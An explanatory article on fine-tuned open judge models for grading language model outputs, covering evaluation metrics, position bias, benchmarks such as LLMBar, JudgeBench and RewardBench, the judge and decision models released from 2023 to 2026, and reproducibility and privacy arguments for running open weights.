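# Fine-tuned open judge models for grading language model outputs

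## What a fine-tuned judge model is and how it is tested

A fine-tuned open judge is a language model that its developers have trained further, on examples of grading, to grade text from other language models. Its developers have also published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it. Such judges are useful because no simple program can check whether a summary is clear or an explanation helpful, though a program can check a sum or run code, and paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. In 2023 researchers began to study language models as graders in earnest. Some gave grading instructions to general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and others trained smaller models to grade. *FairJudge* (2026) lists four of these smaller models from 2023, PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, to pick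 the best of several answers, and as a reward signal when they train a new model.

### One item, and the terms it needs

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives a small example of the task. The request states that a band, the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, released two albums of its own, and asks how many it would have produced with two more. The first answer is "4". The second breaks off after the words "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The JudgeLM model scores the first answer 10 and the second 1, and adds a short explanation that the second is incomplete and the first accurate. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie, so the verdict here is for answer 1. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, rank this pair in the wrong order. On one of them, ROUGE-1, "4" scores 0.00 and the fragment scores 0.30 because it repeats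 the band's name.

A fine-tuned judge, such as JudgeLM, is a model trained on examples of grading. A prompted judge is a general model that is told to grade but has not been trained for it. A scalar reward model gives an answer a single number and writes no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Judges that write their output as text, including JudgeLM, are called generative judges.

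Grading comes in two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. In pointwise grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a full comparison of 20 models takes 190 verdicts per question, while pointwise grading takes 20 scores. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. JudgeLM combines elements of both formats by reading two answers together and scoring each.

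A rubric is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. For the album question, a rubric might give 5 to a correct total with the working shown, 3 to a correct total alone, and 1 to an answer without a total. JudgeLM had no such rubric, and its score of 10 for a bare "4" would be hard to justify under this one. A reference answer is an answer known or assumed to be good, which the judge sees for comparison. Here, it explains that two albums plus two more makes four. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade their items with and without a reference, its scores and judgments differed on most of them.

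The fine-tuned judge in that project learned to imitate the judgments of a stronger model, called the teacher. The teacher was GPT-4, which produced the scores and reasons for 100,000 training items. PandaLM's developers used GPT-3.5 as the teacher.

### Agreement with whom

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of test items on which its verdict matches the label. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs without ties and about 33% when "tie" is a third possible verdict. Accuracy estimates how well the judge reproduces people's choices if people wrote the labels, and how well it imitates the teacher if the teacher wrote them.

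Agreement with GPT-4 and agreement with humans are different claims, but some papers conflate them. Zhu and colleagues measure how often JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4's verdicts, and their abstract presents the result as surpassing the agreement between humans. The human figure comes from MT-Bench, which is a different set of questions. They also write that they checked and re-annotated their test items themselves, but the results use GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses human labels for its main test and GPT-4's labels for extra tests in law and biology, which the paper attributes to a lack of time.

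A hypothetical example shows how much a judge's agreement with its teacher can differ from its agreement with people. Suppose a judge matches its teacher on 90 of 100 pairs, with no ties, and the teacher matches the human labels on 80. The judge matches the human labels on 90 pairs if its 10 disagreements with the teacher are all on pairs the teacher got wrong, and on 70 if they are all on pairs the teacher got right. Its agreement with people could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and finding the actual figure requires human labels.

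Human labels are noisy. In the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, two people agreed on 81% of votes when Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, and on 63% when they included them. No judge can agree with every vote when some votes contradict each other. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) mistakenly compare the 63% with the 50% baseline, which applies to the 81%.

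Cohen's kappa is a correction for this sort of thing. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two labelers would reach by chance given how often each uses each label, and rescales so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Wang and colleagues report average kappas of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88 for the three annotators of the PandaLM test set. The labels comprise 422 wins for the first response, 472 for the second and 105 ties. Two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 41% of the time, so a kappa of 0.85 corresponds to raw agreement on roughly 91% of the items. Comparing this with the lower agreement on MT-Bench is unfair to MT-Bench, because Wang and colleagues calculated the kappas after dropping the items on which their annotators diverged strongly, which cut the set from about 2,500 items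 to about 1,000.

For pointwise scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. With $x_i$ for the judge's score on answer $i$, $y_i$ for the human score, and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It does not measure whether one set is higher overall than the other. Say people give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is 0.94, although the judge matched the human score only twice and gave the worst answer a 3. This may not matter much for ranking models, but it matters a great deal for a threshold such as "reject everything below 3", where one should also check exact matches or the average error.

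### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears, usually first. This is called position bias, and the standard check is to run every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders.

Take a judge that grades 100 pairs, none of them ties:

| | Right in the second order | Wrong in the second order |
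|---|---|---|
| **Right in the first order** | 66 | 14 |
| **Wrong in the first order** | 12 | 8 |

The judge's accuracy is 80% in the first order (66 + 14) and 78% in the second (66 + 12). Its consistent accuracy is 66%. The verdict changed with the order on 26 pairs, but the two ordinary accuracies are nearly equal because the flips in one direction almost cancel the flips in the other. At the extreme, a judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders on every pair, so its average accuracy is 50% and its consistent accuracy is 0%.

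There is no settled rule for scoring the 26 pairs with contradictory verdicts, and the choice changes the reported accuracy a lot. Zeng and colleagues report the average accuracy over both orders, here 79%, and a positional agreement rate, the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. That rate is 74% here because it includes the 8 pairs the judge gets wrong both times. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts a contradiction as an error, which gives 66%. Zheng and colleagues treat a contradiction as a tie, and one of their two calculations excludes ties, which gives 66 out of 74, or 89%. All these figures come from the same verdicts, so results from different papers should not be compared without checking which rule each paper uses.

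The guessing rate changes too. A judge that flips a fresh coin at every showing is right twice in a row on 25% of pairs. Tan and colleagues nevertheless read JudgeBench scores against a random baseline of 50%. That baseline suits a scalar reward model, which scores each answer separately and so cannot contradict itself when the order changes, but it is too high for a generative judge that guesses. (Their rule is slightly milder than plain consistent accuracy, since a win in one order and a tie in the other still counts as a win.)

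### The test sets

The benchmarks below differ mainly in what the label records. In the two oldest it records what people liked.

To build the PandaLM test set, Wang and colleagues took instructions from an existing human-written evaluation set and paired answers from five small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Three hired annotators independently labeled each pair as a win for either side or a tie, and 999 pairs remained after filtering.

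For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on which answer was better.

Preference labels make a judge model's errors hard to interpret, because a verdict that disagrees with the label may only reflect a difference in taste. Later test sets therefore use pairs of answers where one is better for a reason that people can check.

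**LLMBar** is a set of 419 pairs of answers that Zeng and colleagues curated by hand. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 pairs from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the bad answer typically has the more polished tone or format, often because a stronger model wrote it in reply to a similar but different instruction. Zeng and colleagues labeled the pairs themselves, and two experts agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 80 pairs. They also filtered the adversarial pairs, removing most candidates on which ChatGPT-based judges chose correctly, so this part is by construction harder for ChatGPT than for other models.

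To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues started from difficult questions with known solutions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several answers to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer. The labels come from automatic checks against the solution or test cases, with a second model to catch answers that failed only on formatting. Taking both answers from the same model removes most differences in style. Because the set is small, the sampling error at an accuracy near 50% is about 5 percentage points either way on the whole set and about 15 on the 42 coding pairs. Small gaps between two judges are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

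Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to separate substance from style. One example pairs an answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition with a copy that says "entanglement" instead. A scalar reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer wrong one 4.66. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so the first comparison counts as a full success. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" those with equal styles, and "easy" those in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Labels come from unit tests for code, known solutions for mathematics, and human checks of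 deliberately inserted factual errors for chat. For safety, the type of prompt determines whether a refusal or a helpful reply is correct. The paper gives two counts for the chat part, 183 and 129. The smaller one brings the total to 1,327 prompts, which is consistent with the 1.33 thousand in *AdaJudge* (2026).

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, drawn largely from existing data sets. How a pair was made usually determines which response is labeled better: working code over code with a bug, a refusal over a harmful reply, or, in much of the chat part, a strong model's answer over a weak model's, with human verification. Liu and colleagues object to pairing strong models with weak ones because a grader can do well on these pairs by recognizing the stronger model's style. RewardBench also includes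 all 419 LLMBar pairs, which make up over nine tenths of its hard chat category, so results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved to 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Outside one category, called Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Ties has questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score there depends on whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The source of the labels varies by category. Small programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u", and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand.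 For the 475 factuality prompts, about a quarter of the total, the labels are verdicts on which two language models agreed, with spot checks by the researchers, so accuracy on these prompts mostly measures agreement with other models.

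## The open judge models released since 2023

Developers have published judges with anywhere from under 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters (weights). These judges are all called "open", but developers differ in what they publish besides the weights. Public weights let people keep using the same version of a judge indefinitely. If the training data is also public, they can check whether it included a test item, or retrain the judge from a newer base model (the general model a developer starts from). A hosted-only judge offers neither benefit, because its maker runs it and sells access over the internet.

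A license limits what people may do with downloaded weights. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification, while the Creative Commons license CC BY-NC 4.0 forbids commercial use. The base model's license can still apply to a judge released under a different one, and so can the terms of the teacher model's owner. prometheus-eval, the group behind the Prometheus 2 judges, releases them under Apache 2.0 but warns that the models and their training data are subject to OpenAI's terms of use for generated data. Those terms restrict the use of OpenAI's outputs to build competing models, and whether a judge competes with GPT-4 is a legal question.

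The table covers the main generative judges from 2023 to 2025. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Released | Judge | Maker | Base model and sizes | Grading format | License and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | PandaLM | Peking University, Westlake University, Microsoft Research Asia | LLaMA; 7B, 70B | Pairwise, with ties | 7B weights, data and code public; non-commercial base |
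| Oct. 2023 | Auto-J | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | Llama 2 Chat; 13B | Pointwise and pairwise | Weights, data and code public; Llama 2 license |
| Oct. 2023 | Prometheus | KAIST and partners | Llama 2 Chat; 7B, 13B | Pointwise, with a rubric | Weights, data and code public; Llama 2 base |
| Oct. 2023 | JudgeLM | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and partners | Vicuna; 7B, 13B, 33B | Scores two answers together | Weights, data and code public; non-commercial |
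| May 2024 | Prometheus 2 | prometheus-eval | Mistral; 7B, 8x7B | Pointwise and pairwise | Apache 2.0; data public, under OpenAI's terms |
| July 2024 | Lynx | Patronus AI | Llama 3; 8B, 70B | Pass or fail against a source text | Weights public; CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Aug. 2024 | Self-Taught Evaluator | Meta | Llama 3 and 3.1; 70B | Pairwise | Weights and synthetic data public; Llama base |
| Sept. 2024 | Flow Judge | Flow AI | Phi-3.5-mini; 3.8B | Pointwise, with a rubric | Weights public; Apache 2.0 |
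| Sept. 2024 | Skywork-Critic | Skywork | Llama 3.1; 8B, 70B | Pairwise | Weights public; Llama base |
| Sept. 2024 | SFR-Judge | Salesforce | Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo; 8B, 12B, 70B | Pointwise, pairwise, yes/no | Method public; status of weights unconfirmed |
| Oct. 2024 | CompassJudger-1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Qwen2.5; 1.5B to 32B | Pointwise and pairwise | Weights public; Apache 2.0 |
| Dec. 2024 | GLIDER | Patronus AI | Phi-3.5-mini; 3.8B | Pointwise, with a rubric | Weights public; CC BY-NC 4.0 |
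| Jan. 2025 | Selene Mini | Atla | Llama 3.1; 8B | Pointwise, pairwise, yes/no | Weights public; Llama base |
| Spring 2025 | JudgeLRM | National University of Singapore and partners | Qwen2.5; 3B, 7B | Scores two answers together | Weights public |
| May 2025 | RM-R1 | University of Illinois and partners | Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-distilled models; 7B to 32B | Pairwise | Weights, data and code public |

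### The academic judges of 2023

Wang and colleagues built PandaLM specifically to choose the settings for training other models. They wanted to find the best optimizer, learning rate and number of passes through the data for each of five small models. Every candidate setting produces another model to compare, which makes human grading impractical, so they used PandaLM to compare the models' answers. On 170 test instructions, human experts preferred the models trained with PandaLM's settings on an average of 79.8 and the models trained with default settings on 25.2, and the rest were ties. GPT-4's verdicts favored PandaLM's settings by a smaller margin, 47.0 to 26.2.

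This is a good test because it measures whether the judge served its purpose, not only whether it agreed with a set of labels. But it doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. The defaults came from an earlier project, Alpaca, and a search guided by a cruder measure might also have beaten them.

PandaLM writes a verdict, a short reason and its own reference answer. Wang and colleagues cut the training inputs off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 English words for the request and both answers together. This limit worked for the short answers of 2023, but makes PandaLM a poor choice for grading the much longer answers of current models.

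The other three judges released in 2023 each loosened a restriction. JudgeLM added training methods that reduce position bias and let the judge work with or without a reference answer. Auto-J combined pointwise and pairwise grading in one model, with separate criteria for 58 types of request. Prometheus let the user write the rubric, so the same judge could grade politeness for one task and factual accuracy for another.

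### The more flexible judges of 2024

Prometheus 2 is the judge to look at first in this group because the prometheus-eval documentation is good enough to use it without reading the paper. Its weights are a merge of two models' weights, which lets it do both pointwise grading and pairwise comparison.

For pointwise grading, the user supplies the instruction, the response, a reference answer that would earn a 5, and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. For pairwise comparison, the user supplies the instruction, both responses, a reference answer and a criterion without score descriptions. In both cases the judge writes its feedback, then a result marker, then the score or the letter of the better response, so a short program can extract the verdict. The prompt must also follow the conversation format of the Mistral base model. According to prometheus-eval, the judge may behave unexpectedly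 if it doesn't, so the project recommends using its own wrapper code.

The need for a reference answer is easy to overlook when choosing a judge. Someone grading 10,000 customer emails doesn't have a reference answer for each one, and generating them with a stronger model brings back part of the cost that the small judge was meant to save.

Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator showed that a judge can learn from synthetic pairs of answers, without human preference labels. Skywork-Critic only compares pairs of answers, which suits filtering preference data. SFR-Judge does yes/no classification in addition to the two usual formats, scoring single answers and comparing pairs. CompassJudger-1 can judge in the output format a user chooses and still answer ordinary requests. Its smallest version has only 1.5 billion parameters.

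### Small judges from evaluation companies

Flow AI, Patronus AI and Atla all worked on tools for testing AI applications. Their customers needed to grade many outputs cheaply, often without sending private text to OpenAI. A small model that runs on one graphics card meets that need. A free judge is also good advertising for a paid product. Atla, for example, gave away Selene Mini and offered the larger Selene 1 as a hosted service.

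**Flow Judge** has 3.8 billion parameters and grades one answer at a time against the user's rubric, using either pass/fail or a three- or five-point scale. Flow AI trained it on synthetic data and claimed results comparable to larger models on both its own held-out items and outside benchmarks. Its Apache 2.0 license makes it the simplest company-built judge to use in a commercial product.

**Lynx** judges only whether an answer is faithful to the documents that the system retrieved. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a pass or a fail. Patronus AI, the company that trained it, claimed that Lynx beat GPT-4o on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 items that the company assembled itself. Lynx is not useful for grading poems or advice, because there is no source document to check them against.

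**GLIDER** is the more general of the two Patronus judges. It accepts any criterion the user writes and highlights the phrases that mattered most for the score, which helps a person check the verdict quickly. Patronus AI trained it on 183 criteria in 685 subject areas. The company claimed that GLIDER's scores correlated better with human scores than GPT-4o's did on the FLASK benchmark. It also claimed that GLIDER performed comparably to models 17 times its size and that people agreed with it 91.3% of the time. The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree with each other on the same items. Both Patronus judges carry the non-commercial license, so a business needs a separate agreement to use them in a product.

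**Selene Mini** has 8 billion parameters. Atla claimed that the model beat GPT-4o-mini and the other small judges on average across 11 benchmarks and scored highest among generative models of its size on RewardBench. Atla also cited the model's early first place in Judge Arena, a public site where visitors vote between judges, but Atla helped create that site.

The companies reported all these results themselves and compared their judges with OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini is a weak baseline for someone choosing a judge in late 2026. The open weights remain usable whatever happens to the companies, unlike a hosted model such as Selene 1, but a judge that nobody maintains stays on its old base model.

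### The reasoning judges of 2025

In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts, to train judges that reason at length before they decide. JudgeLRM applied this to models as small as 3 billion parameters. RM-R1 first sorts the request by type. If it is a reasoning problem, the judge solves it and checks the answers against its own solution. Otherwise, it writes a rubric for that request. Meta's J1 used similar training. Writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power on every verdict, and the models that appeared the following autumn wrote little or none.

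### The decision models of autumn 2026

The company TypeSafe announced Jev, a decision model, on 15 September 2026. Jev reads a text and a set of questions and returns a probability for every allowed answer without generating text. A question can ask for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a rubric, so Jev can do both pointwise grading and pairwise comparison.

Jev is available only as a hosted service. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data (Rastogi, 2026, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*). Other developers copied the interface within weeks. The Decision Index, a public leaderboard of such models, had 112 entries on 6 October (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) and 228 by 25 October (Subramanian, 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev*).

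Many of these are prompted judges rather than fine-tuned ones in the strict sense. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) covers 23 open configurations, and five of them are plain models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers took these models' answers from the probability of each option's letter rather than from generated text. SemIf, one of the projects in *Our Own Jev* (2026), does the same with an unmodified 4B Qwen model.

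Even the trained models may have had little grading data. Jared Palmer trained the 0.8B, 4B and 9B versions of his model Kev on public classification data, generated policy records, consumer complaints and material about developer tools, with no human preference data. He used HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model answers, only for the 27B version. The smaller versions are probably best described as general classifiers that can also grade.

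The table lists the main decision models whose openness is clear.

| Model | Maker | Available | Sizes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe | 15 Sept. 2026 | Unpublished | Hosted only |
| Laya | Convai Innovations | By 22 Sept. 2026 | Small encoder model | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Kev 1.0 | Jared Palmer | 1 Oct. 2026 | 0.8B, 4B, 9B, 27B | Weights under Apache 2.0; training mix published |
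| pplx-decider | Perplexity AI | By 6 Oct. 2026 | 4.5B, 27B | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Clef and Clef-flash | Cloudflare | By 7 Oct. 2026 | 27B, 9B | Weights under Apache 2.0; training data private |
| GLiDE | Fastino | By 7 Oct. 2026 | 27.8B | Weights public; commercial limits |
| Decision 1.0 to 3.0 | vLLM Semantic Router project | Version 2.0 by 7 Oct. 2026 | 0.6B to 27B | Weights public; data sources listed for 1.0, none published for 3.0 |

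Anyone can download GLiDE's weights, but Subramanian notes that an organization with more than $10 million in revenue needs a separate agreement for commercial use, which includes internal use. Fastino markets GLiDE as a "thinking" model, but the downloadable version answers in a single pass. Tests of the hosted service may therefore reveal little about the downloadable version.

Clef has a milder form of this problem. *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* reports that Cloudflare cut the price of hosted Clef-flash to $0.038 per million input tokens and, to make this possible, reduced its maximum input from 64,000 to 24,000 tokens. The downloadable weights did not change and can take 256,000 tokens. The same announcement adds Clef-omni, which also accepts audio and video, to what Cloudflare calls its open-weight family.

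Public data matters most to people who want to improve a judge or find out why it works. Rastogi compared the designs of several decision models fairly by training them all on the same data. This was possible because the report on Decision 1.0 lists its public sources, which Rastogi largely followed in assembling a training mix. Cloudflare keeps Clef's data private but has published the code for the part of the model that scores the options, so Rastogi could rebuild that part and train it on the same mix. Nobody can do this for Jev. The project behind *Our Own Jev* trained its own small models with the recipe and data of an earlier project, Eikos.

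#### Vendor claims and outside tests

Cloudflare claims that a Clef model scored highest on 7 of 10 decision benchmarks, ahead of Jev and other open models. The examples it gives include sorting bank customers' messages by intent and choosing the right software function to call. These are reasonable tests of a decision model, but none of the examples involves judging which of two answers is better.

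Clef has scored below Jev in outside tests of judging. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and 21 decision models with public weights on the same 4,850 judgments, drawn from RewardBench, JudgeBench and a set of factual claims to check against evidence. Clef was right on 82.7% and Jev on 88.3%. Subramanian later found a much wider gap on LLMBar, where Clef scored 64.0% and a newer version of Jev scored 87.4%. Clef's score there rose to 81.1% when it answered a checklist of yes/no questions about each response separately, so much of its weakness seems to come from the pairwise format.

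Cloudflare's speed claims also depend on the setup. Cloudflare measured a median of 209 milliseconds for Clef and 524 for Jev, but Li and colleagues measured 152 for Jev from their own location. Clef took 93 milliseconds on a dedicated graphics card. The server's distance and load can easily affect speed more than the choice of model does.

Six of the 21 open models tested by Li and colleagues came within sampling error of Jev's accuracy, so users no longer need a hosted-only judge to get that level of performance. Perplexity's 27B model, which has an Apache 2.0 license, was one of the two best, at 89.0%. Laya scored below chance on the RewardBench pairs. The version tested reads only the first 512 tokens of the input and cuts off the rest without refusing the request, so it often could not have read both answers in full.

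The two studies appear to disagree about whether the Decision Index, a leaderboard with no judging tasks, can help someone choose a judge model. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between a model's place on it and its judging accuracy across 17 open models, while Subramanian found a correlation of 0.96 across 12 models. The results probably differ because the samples covered different ranges of models. The 17 were all among the top 22 on the leaderboard, while the 12 ran from strong models to Kev-4B, which scored about half as much as the best of them. The leaderboard can therefore help rule out weak models, but it is of little use for choosing between good ones.

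The two most accurate decision models Subramanian tested, DReX-Max from Nace AI and d1-ultra from Liquid, are missing from the table above. Subramanian used both through OpenRouter, a service that hosts models from many companies. Mercury-Decide, Microsoft Decision-1 and Span-02 were also used that way. An OpenRouter listing doesn't show whether a model's weights are public, since Clef is listed there too. Anyone who needs to run one of these models locally should check for downloadable weights and a license before testing it.

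### Which older judges are still in use

People still use Prometheus 2 more than two years after its release. The prometheus-eval Hugging Face page for the 7B version showed 13,776 downloads in the month to late August 2026. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so fewer people than that downloaded it.

Some older projects also continued under new names. Shanghai AI Laboratory released CompassJudger-2 in July 2025, and M-Prometheus, a multilingual successor to the Prometheus models, came out the same year. For either design, the newer model is the better starting point.

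Researchers seem less interested in comparing new models with the old judges. Li and colleagues compared Jev with fourteen prompted judges and two reward models in their main experiment, and Subramanian compared decision models with prompted judges. Neither included PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus or any of the company judges. Someone who already runs Flow Judge or Selene Mini therefore has no direct comparison with the models of 2026, but can make one by running the old judge and a new one on the same few hundred items with human labels.

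## Reproducibility and independence as reasons to run an open judge

By late 2023, researchers routinely used GPT-4 to grade long answers, and the developers of the first open judges objected to depending on it. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, named three problems: closed source, version changes outside the user's control, and cost. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues added the risk of leaking data. With their premises spelled out, the arguments run as follows:

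- A grading result is reproducible only if another group can run the same judge. The company behind a hosted judge can change or withdraw it. Results from a hosted judge may therefore become impossible to reproduce.
- A judge has to read the text it grades, and a hosted judge reads it on another company's servers. An organization that may not share its text therefore needs a judge it can run itself.
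- Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model, and its owner is a business with its own interests. Researchers who rely on it give that business control over what counts as a fair evaluation.
- Hosted grading is expensive. Kim and colleagues estimated over $2,000 for testing four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items.

The cost argument depends on current prices. In *K-Bench* (2026), for instance, 4,806 assessments by judges from three companies cost $996.99. The other three arguments depend less on the date.

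### Hosted judges do change

OpenAI has been retiring the models that graded the early benchmarks. According to its *Deprecations* page, GPT-4-0314 shut down on 26 March 2026, and GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo were due to follow on 23 October. OpenAI has since scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3 for 11 December 2026, and of GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o versions for 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January date only three months ahead.

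Once a benchmark's judge model is unavailable, new models can't be given scores comparable to the old ones. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data, GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 questions with answers from GPT-4-0314. Those baseline answers are saved, but once OpenAI has shut down the last version of GPT-4, nobody can use it to compare a new model's answers with them.

The name of a hosted model can also point to different models over time, so a study that records only such a name does not identify which model it used as a judge. In early 2025, Microsoft planned to upgrade its customers' deployments of a GPT-4 preview version to GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026.

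Changing the judge can change scores a lot. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the same MT-Bench answers averaged 3.36 out of 10 when GPT-4 graded them and 2.48 when GPT-4 Turbo did. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average shifted by more than chance would explain in all five pairs, with the largest shift being 133 points. The models all ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so changes in the serving software may account for part of these shifts. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the English half of the study.

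Rankings often change less than scores when the judge is replaced. *MedEvoEval* (2026) re-scored the saved outputs of four models with two replacement judges, and the ranking stayed the same. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a second judge gave nine models scores that were 1.21 to 6.67 points higher out of 100. Such uneven increases could have changed the order of models that were a few points apart.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a much worse case. They gave 300 machine learning research proposals to Mistral-Small 3.1 and its successor, version 3.2. The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when they picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed. The newer version still wrote a different rationale for each proposal, so a person reading a few of its critiques might not have noticed the problem.

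Most of this evidence concerns replacements that a user could know about. There is less evidence that providers silently alter a model under a fixed, dated name. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked for such changes using a fingerprint, an identifier that the DeepSeek service returned with every call. A user who detects a change this way still cannot restore the old model.

### What fixed weights guarantee

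Downloaded weights remain usable after a provider withdraws the model. They don't make upgrades safe, since the Mistral models were also open. Zhang and Yang identified each one by its revision hash, a code for the exact version of the files. Open weights do let the user decline an upgrade, or run both versions on the same items and measure the difference.

Identical weights can produce different verdicts, because the prompt, the decoding settings and the hardware also affect them. When Zhang and Yang reworded their prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The rewording had no such effect on version 3.1. Fine-tuned judges are also sensitive to format. Zhu and colleagues found that a judge trained without reference answers graded poorly when it received them, and vice versa.

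Decoding settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperatures above zero, it picks partly at random, so two runs can differ. At zero, called greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same output every time.

In practice, rounding errors can change the output. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the sum of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 depends on the order of addition, because the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time rounds back down to 1 each time. The order in which graphics cards add numbers depends on the type of card, the number of cards and how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide which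 one the model writes, and the model then continues from that token.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, and 1.71 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons more briefly. On the larger MATH500 set, both were close to 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation nearly vanished.

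These models were solving problems, but the same thing can happen to a judge. Reasoning judges such as RM-R1, which in some versions starts from a DeepSeek-distilled model, are probably the most susceptible. JudgeLM writes its scores first, so it has few tokens in which to diverge before the verdict. Even with a decision model, a small change in the probability can push an item across a threshold. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines this kind of variation in the probabilities.

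Yuan and colleagues recommend either using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run or sampling several runs and reporting the average with error bars. Users of a hosted judge usually have only the second option. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) took the median of three GPT-4o judgments on MT-Bench because the judge's output varied even at temperature zero.

### Keeping private text in house

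The privacy argument is sound, but it depends on where the judge runs. Someone who uses an open judge through a hosting service still sends the text to another company.

The privacy argument also applies only to private text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene coach, used a local Gemma model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to grade the same 1,200 responses, and sent no patient data to the hosted models. An organization that can remove the private parts of its text can still use a hosted judge.

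### Does a judge trained by GPT-4 share its preferences?

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Prometheus on scores and feedback that GPT-4 wrote. Running it doesn't require OpenAI's servers, but it may still give higher scores to the kind of writing GPT-4 scores highly. They report a correlation of 0.897 between Prometheus's scores and human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4. A judge's scores can correlate this well with human scores and still be slightly biased toward one family of models.

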